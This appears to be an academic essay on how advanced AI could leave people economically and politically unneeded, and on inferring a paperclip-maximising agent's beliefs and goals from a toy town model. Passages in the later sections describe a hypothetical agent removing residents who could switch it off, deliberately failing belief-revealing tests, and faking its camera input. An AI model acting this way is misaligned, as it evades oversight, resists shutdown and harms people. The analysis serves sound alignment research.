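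Horses' usefulness protected their numbers better than their welfare. A farmer had reason to feed a horse and treat its lameness, since a lame horse can't plough. But an owner might also have had reason to wear a horse out. Suppose a cab horse costs $60 to replace. If its owner works it gently, it earns $100 a year after feed and lasts ten years. If he works it hard, it earns $130 a year and lasts four. After replacement costs, gentle work brings him $94 a year and hard work $115. So he'll work his horses hard, and there will be as many horses as before, but their lives will be short and miserable.

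The United States now has more than six million horses, and their owners keep most of them for riding, sport or company. Better tractors don't threaten these horses, because their owners want something tractors can't provide.

The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Owners decided how many foals to breed, but people decide whether to have children, so we can't use the fall in the number of horses to predict the human population. Horses also can't own property, vote or strike. People who lost their jobs to machines could live on rent, dividends or a pension, and vote for a government that protected these. But a strike gets workers nothing if machines can replace them, and property rights are worth little without courts to enforce them.

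### Wages when machines can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which machines can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, which keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand and might include live performance and hospitality.

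In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If only people did an essential task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold back the economy until machines did the task too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

A person's wage can then be no higher than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her, just as the horse's work was worth no more than the cost of the tractor. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

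Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount that it would take to do everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit. Suppose there are 100 workers, that replacing each takes one unit, and that A is 1.

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

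Output rises fiftyfold while wages stay the same, and labour's share approaches zero. To illustrate how far the share could fall, Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all computers in the distant future. Eight billion brains would total at most about 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of the computers' capacity. He puts the present capacity of computers at only about 10²¹, so by this measure most of the fall in labour's share is still to come.

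A falling share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Restrepo proves that their total wages can't fall below what they earned before machines could do any of their work, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose each worker produced 1 unit of output in the old economy and wages have since fallen to 0.8. A few workers could leave, set up a zone without machines and produce 1 each. The rest of the economy would lose only 0.8 for each of them, so total output would rise. In a competitive economy that already produces as much as it can, no such gain is possible, so wages must be at least 1.

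The proof fails if the workers in the zone need something that machines can also use. Suppose a worker needs a field to produce her 1 unit, of which 0.6 is her wage and 0.4 is rent. Machines then arrive that can produce 3 units on the same field, and her labour elsewhere is worth only 0.2. Her income rises from 1 to 3.2 if she owns the field, but falls from 0.6 to 0.2 if she rents it. Restrepo accepts that wages could fall this way, but argues that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own these resources. He also expects machines to make land and energy less scarce.

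His reassurance therefore depends on who owns the land and on whether machines or their owners respect property. In *Discussion*, a reply published with the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They observe that the proof starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already gain from partial automation and could lose if the economy moved to full automation. They also warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to keep workers' pay below what their work is worth.

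Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption about computing power. The yearly improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though those figures are old and don't cover specialised AI chips. The reply also cites an estimate that, for some visual tasks computers can already do, employing people will remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halve every year. People could therefore stay useful long after machines become able to replace them.

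### States that can do without taxpayers

Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what happens when a state needs its people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual explanation, which is that a government that doesn't tax its citizens gives them less reason to take part in politics, and can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

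The evidence on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil might not be the cause, since many oil exporters are neighbours with a similar history. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit.

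If Ross and Andersen are right, oil revenue weakened the link between the state's income and its citizens' influence by replacing taxes. Haber and Menaldo argue that much of oil's apparent effect was never causal. Even if the effect is real, it isn't inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one, and saves much of the revenue for later generations.

### Gradual disempowerment

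Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's influence over institutions much more thoroughly than oil has. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. In their view, institutions also serve people because institutions can't work without them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. The need for educated workers gave authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan a reason to invest in schools, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

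As AI takes over these roles, the argument goes, institutions lose their reasons to look after people. This could happen without the machines plotting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Culture could change in the same way. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, but if machines can spread beliefs among themselves, a belief could survive even if it harms people badly.

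Attempts to fix one institution may strain another further. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food without working, but the state they rely on no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep a good standard of living for some time while losing influence. In the worst case, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

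Here too, the link ends because a substitute appears. This can happen without anyone pursuing profit or power harder, although Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to pursue them harder as well.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Slavery is hard to reconcile with this claim, because plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and used their labour without serving them. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need, and enslaved people, like horses, could rarely do so. Pensioners are also a difficult case, because most of them no longer work, yet many states support them generously. But pensioners still have influence through their votes, their savings and relatives who pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could cause people to lose every means of influence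 at once.

Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. If progress stopped halfway, companies and governments would still need many people. A sudden upheaval could also lead voters to act while they still had power.

The question can't be settled from history, because no state has ever managed without people. Oil states came closest, but they still needed soldiers and officials, so even a firm finding about them would test only a weak version of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the change directly, for example by measuring labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. Tracking GDP alone would not reveal the change, since in both their scenario and Restrepo's model GDP keeps growing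 after people are no longer necessary.

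## What knowledge of the agent's world model would settle the question

To predict what a particular paperclip maximiser will do to a particular town, we need to know what the agent believes about its options and what those options would really do. We can't make that prediction from labour's share of GDP, though it may show that people are becoming less necessary.

### The agent's beliefs and the real environment

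The plan m that the maximiser chooses, which came up earlier in the formula for its gain over a baseline, is

m = the plan π with the largest Ê[P | π],

where Ê is an average calculated with the agent's world model. The town then gets E[W | m], an average in the real environment.

Wellbeing doesn't appear in the formula for m, so the agent can be completely wrong about wellbeing, or have no concept of it, and still choose the same plan, unless wellbeing affects the number of paperclips.

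An error about paperclips matters only if it changes which plan the agent ranks first. In the town with five plans, an agent that expects 50 paperclips from conversion instead of 10 still chooses the same plan as a well-informed agent. The next table shows errors that change the choice. The large factory yields 7 paperclips throughout, and the agent knows this.

| Real yield of conversion | Yield the agent expects | What the agent does | Paperclips | Wellbeing |
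|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Converts the town | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | Builds the large factory | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | Builds the large factory | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | Converts the town | 3 | 0 |

Correcting the agent's beliefs would be a disaster for the residents in the second row and a rescue in the last.

A good result can also come about by accident. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis gets so nervous that he loses control and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He got what he wanted, but not through his plan, because he thought the pedestrian was someone else. Similarly, residents who do well under a paperclip maximiser can't tell from their wellbeing alone whether it needs them or has misjudged a plan that would destroy them.

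### When conversion might fail

Suppose a failed conversion destroys the town and yields no paperclips. If the agent thinks conversion will succeed with probability p, it expects 10p paperclips from attempting it and 7 from the large factory. It therefore attempts conversion only if p is above 0.7.

Two agents with the same goal can therefore act in opposite ways. An agent that puts the chance of success at 0.75 expects 7.5 paperclips and attempts conversion, which leaves wellbeing at 0. An agent that puts the chance at 0.65 expects only 6.5, so it builds the large factory and wellbeing rises to 8. Once an agent attempts conversion, the residents lose the town whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the real chance of success makes no difference to them.

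In general, the agent attempts conversion if its estimate of success is above

(paperclips from the best plan that spares the town) / (paperclips from a successful conversion).

Both of these numbers come from the agent's world model. The table shows how some of its other beliefs would change the threshold.

| What the agent believes | Chance of success it requires |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 0.7 |
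| Another plan would yield 9 paperclips and spare the town | 0.9 |
| Fighting the residents would destroy 2 of the 10 paperclips | 0.875 |
| Without human engineers, its machines would break down after 6 paperclips | It never makes the attempt |
| Conversion has never occurred to it | It never makes the attempt |

The second row means that we need to know which peaceful plans the agent has considered, as well as which violent ones. Someone who wanted to protect the town could show the agent a better peaceful plan. In the fourth row, the residents are safe because the agent thinks it has no substitute for them. If it wrongly believed that its robots could replace the engineers, it would convert the town, and its machines would then deteriorate.

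The agent's time horizon can make it either safer or more dangerous. Suppose the large factory makes 7 paperclips every year, while conversion is certain to succeed but uses up the town and yields 10 paperclips only once. An agent that cares only about the coming year converts the town. An agent that plans for ten years runs the factory for nine and converts the town in the tenth. An agent that plans with no end date, and cares nearly as much about later years as early ones, never converts it.

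Patience has the opposite effect if conversion builds new machinery that makes nothing in the first year and 10 paperclips every later year. Over three years, conversion yields 20 paperclips and the factory 21, so the town survives. Over four years, conversion yields 30 and the factory 28, so the town does not survive.

### What the agent counts as a paperclip

We also need to know what the agent's goal refers to. A goal defined in terms of the things in an agent's world model may stop making sense when the model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent that learned classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what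 its goal now means.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal with a map φ, which assigns each state in the new model a set of probabilities over states in the old one. The value of a new state is the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions cover the results of the agent's actions and what it would observe.

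He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search found several possible maps between the two corridors, and the best one matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

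A goal about the middle of the corridor doesn't translate as neatly. The best map treats the new middle square as the old second square with a probability of about one half, and as the old third square otherwise. An agent that wanted to stand on the second square from the left would therefore value the new middle square about half as much, though nothing in its original goal corresponds to this partial value. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models.

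What happens to people could depend on how a paperclip maximiser's goal is translated into its world model. If a paperclip must be a piece of bent steel, the agent competes with people for steel. If a simulated paperclip counts, it competes for computers and electricity instead. If a paperclip counts only while it holds together papers that somebody wants to keep, the agent needs people with papers, whether or not they are happy.

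Designers could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and the agent might manipulate those inputs. A machine that maximised the number of paperclips in its camera feed could show the camera a false picture.

Some concepts should survive a change of model better than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) identifies conditions that guarantee that a concept in one model translates into another. In the simplest exact case, we can work out the concept's value from either of two sets of observations alone, and once we know it, learning one set doesn't help us predict the other. Suppose two crates of paperclips come from the same machine. If we can work out the wire's thickness from either crate, and the crates have nothing else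 in common, wire thickness meets the conditions. Concepts like this don't always exist, and the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately.

Wellbeing may be harder than paperclips to translate into the agent's world model. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people and a machine may divide the world into different states. A machine that learns from people's choices then has to find out which states they have in mind as well as how much they value each one.

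### Wellbeing as an end or as a means

A paperclip maximiser that runs a clinic for its workers may seem to care about them. To find out whether it does, we can change the environment so that the workers' health no longer helps it make paperclips, and see whether it keeps the clinic open.

Suppose the clinic uses resources worth 1 paperclip, prevents sick days that would lose the agent 3 paperclips, and adds 2 units of wellbeing. An agent that wants only paperclips keeps it open, and so does one that maximises P + wW, where P is paperclips, W is wellbeing and w is above zero. If the agent had robots that could do all the work, the pure paperclip maximiser would close the clinic, while the other agent would keep it open if 2w were more than 1. Closing the clinic therefore doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to wellbeing, since it might value a unit at less than half a paperclip. A clinic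 that used fewer resources would be a more sensitive test, but if it used none, even a pure maximiser would have no reason to close it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal version of this test on the idea that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only three times out of four. It goes right, but would go left if it learned that the cheese was now usually there.

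The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If it got the cheese wherever it ended up, changes in the ice would no longer affect its choice. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by cutting off a variable's effects on everything else and checking whether the agent still adapts to changes in that variable.

The test works only if the agent can learn about the change. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Likewise, a trained system with a fixed policy might keep running a clinic that had become useless to it. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues often treat the training process as part of the agent, and ask what policy training would have produced in the changed environment.

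An agent that suspects it is being tested might also keep the clinic open to win people's trust. The workers' wellbeing would then still help it make paperclips, so the researchers wouldn't have removed the connection they meant to remove.

A similar test can distinguish harm an agent uses as a means from harm that is a side effect. In the simplest version of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't have lit the fire if he had been going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

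This difference affects how the town could be protected. A maximiser that converts the town for its steel harms the residents as a side effect, and it has no reason not to spare them if it can get the same steel as easily elsewhere. One that removes the residents because they might switch it off harms them as a means of staying on, so it has a reason to defeat any attempt to protect them.

### Learned goals that confuse means and ends

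A machine that learns its goal from people's choices may mistake their means for their ends. If Alice chooses vegetables instead of ice cream, she may prefer vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. (They are also the researchers who derived the bound on how much information a safe goal must contain.)

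Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

Let ε be 1/98 and M be 100. A full round then lasts 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state. Suppose the machine has learned a reward of 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1, because people seemed pleased whenever the machine reached it.

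| What the agent does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The agent stays in the intermediate state forever, and people get −1 at every step, the lowest average any plan can produce.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

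The value of a state is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that people can expect from that state onwards if the agent acts as they would want. With the figures above, a β of about 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. The theorem is more general. For any β above zero, the agent ends up in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A common way of learning rewards from people can produce much more confusion than this. Researchers show people pairs of short stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and find the rewards that best explain the answers. The usual method assumes that people count only the rewards within each stretch. If people also consider what is likely to follow, the method can give high rewards to states that merely lead to good results. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people compare single steps and the machine has unlimited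 data, it can learn the value instead of the reward, so β is 1.

In an experiment by other researchers, an agent learned rewards from people for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to use a ladder to get to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This is good evidence that the problem can occur outside the three-state example, though the failure was harmless.

Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this. Potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, rewards an agent for moving to a better state and takes the reward away when it moves back, so the agent gains nothing by waiting on the ladder. Van Roy describes another remedy, which is to assume that people's choices depend on both the rewards so far and the value of the state at the end, and to learn the two separately.

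The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same danger in other environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the unpleasant states that lead to them are easy to stay in. Housebuilding might be one such environment. Residents put up with months of noise because they want new homes, but a machine that had learned to value the building work itself might never finish a house.

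### Recovering an agent's beliefs from its behaviour

If we know an agent's goals, we may be able to work out its beliefs from its choices. Richens and colleagues infer probabilities from the tasks that a capable agent chooses to attempt. They ask the agent to perform an action many times and let it choose whether to aim for at most k successes or for more than k. They estimate the probability of success from the value of k at which the agent switches aims. For example, an agent that puts the probability at 0.7 and has 50 attempts should switch when k is around 35.

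The procedure recovers the true probabilities because the theorem assumes that the agent performs its tasks well in the real environment. To recover the agent's beliefs, we have to assume instead that it performs well according to its own world model. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure then recovers those beliefs, with the same limit on the error.

For the town, the estimate might still be too rough to distinguish the agent that puts the chance of conversion at 0.75 from the one that puts it at 0.65. With tasks of 51 sub-goals and a δ of 0.2, as in the earlier example, it can be wrong by about 0.1 when the chance is near 0.7. To guarantee an error below 0.05 for both, the agent would have to handle tasks of about 230 sub-goals.

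The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, and that its rules never change. Richens and colleagues tested the method on random environments of 20 states, with agents that failed completely at some tasks and so broke the theorem's assumption about competence. The method's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer tasks. However, they proved that the choices of an agent that cares only about its next step may reveal nothing about its environment.

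*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Its theorem for agents that choose at random gives a weaker guarantee. With 50 attempts and the same δ, the error for an event that happens half the time is at most about 0.13. For an event with probability 0.001, the limit is about 0.04, forty times the probability itself. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to succeed at far fewer kinds of task than the original theorem assumed.

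A paperclip maximiser presents a further difficulty because the procedure sets a series of tasks and this agent has only one goal. We could reward it with paperclips for each task. But suppose it expects 7.5 paperclips from converting the town, and expects people to switch it off if they discover this. It would then do better to fail the tasks that would reveal that expectation. We also can't convert a town fifty times to see how the agent's choices change, and trials on empty buildings would measure its beliefs about those buildings, not about a town.

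Researchers could examine the agent's internal workings instead of its choices. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may reveal knowledge that the agent has but can't use because it plans too badly.

### Behaviour that fits many goals

Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder, even if we know the environment perfectly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. They allow the planner to be rational, biased or absurd, and prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

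Suppose an agent builds the large factory. It might want paperclips and choose the best plan it knows. Or it might want as few paperclips as possible and always choose the worst plan for achieving that. Watching it in more towns won't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same choices everywhere.

We can't resolve this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, because reversing both the goal and the planner turns the first explanation into the second and adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as one in which a person wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever she wanted. They argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of her wants and biases would be much more complicated. To choose between explanations, we need an assumption that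 we can't infer from behaviour, such as that the agent plans well.

The paper is about people, who often plan poorly. Good planning is a more plausible assumption for a machine that has succeeded at many tasks, but it still doesn't let us distinguish the machine's goal from its beliefs. An agent that builds the large factory might want only paperclips and believe that conversion has a 0.65 chance of success. Another might put the chance at 0.75 but aim to maximise P + 0.3W. It would also build the factory, because it expects a score of 9.4 from the factory and 7.5 from attempting conversion.

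The first agent is more dangerous than the second because it attempts conversion as soon as it puts the chance above 0.7, while the second does so only above 0.94. If both learned that the chance was 0.8, only the first would attempt conversion. We could then tell them apart, but the first would already be destroying its town.

### Plans that nobody can foresee

One objection is that nobody can foresee the plan of a much more capable agent, even with full knowledge of its goal. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play as well as the champion. The agent may also understand things that people don't. Richens and colleagues point out that AI systems already make predictions in some domains that people can't yet model. In the town, the agent's best plan might be a sixth one that nobody has listed.

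But we may not need to know the plan itself. A beginner who can't predict the champion's next move can still be confident that the champion won't give up her queen for nothing. In the town, it could be enough to compare two broad classes of plan, those that leave the buildings standing and those that don't.

Suppose the agent can reach 100 tonnes of steel, including 30 in the town's buildings, and each tonne makes one box of paperclips. No plan that spares the buildings can make more than 70 boxes. If we know of a plan that uses the buildings and makes 80, the agent's best plan must also use some of their steel. A discovery such as a new seam of ore or a thinner paperclip needn't change this, because the agent could use it whether or not it spared the buildings. An agent this capable probably has accurate beliefs about steel, so we can also rely more on facts about the environment.

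The same kind of calculation can't show that the town is safe, because an agent that destroys the town can use all the materials a peaceful agent would, plus the town's steel. We would need other evidence, such as that no machine could run the steelworks without the residents or that an attack would probably fail. These conditions are less likely to hold for a more capable agent.

Knowing a plan's broad class also gives only a rough idea of its effect on wellbeing. For example, the plans that spare the buildings include both the factory that powers the town and the one that runs day and night, and these differ by 5 units of wellbeing.

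Another approach is to draw a diagram with arrows from the agent's decision to the things it affects, and from those things to its goal. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses these arrows, without probabilities, to determine which things an agent could have a reason to observe or control. Ward and colleagues similarly prove that an agent can use an outcome as a means only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence its goal.

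If the residents can switch the agent off, their actions affect the number of paperclips, so the agent may have a reason to control them. We can conclude this without foreseeing how it would control them. But the diagram doesn't show whether the agent would bribe them, look after them or kill them, and it can't rule out harm as a side effect. The diagram also has to match the agent's own world model. If the agent knows of a connection between people and paperclips that we have missed, it may have a reason to help or harm them that isn't in our diagram.
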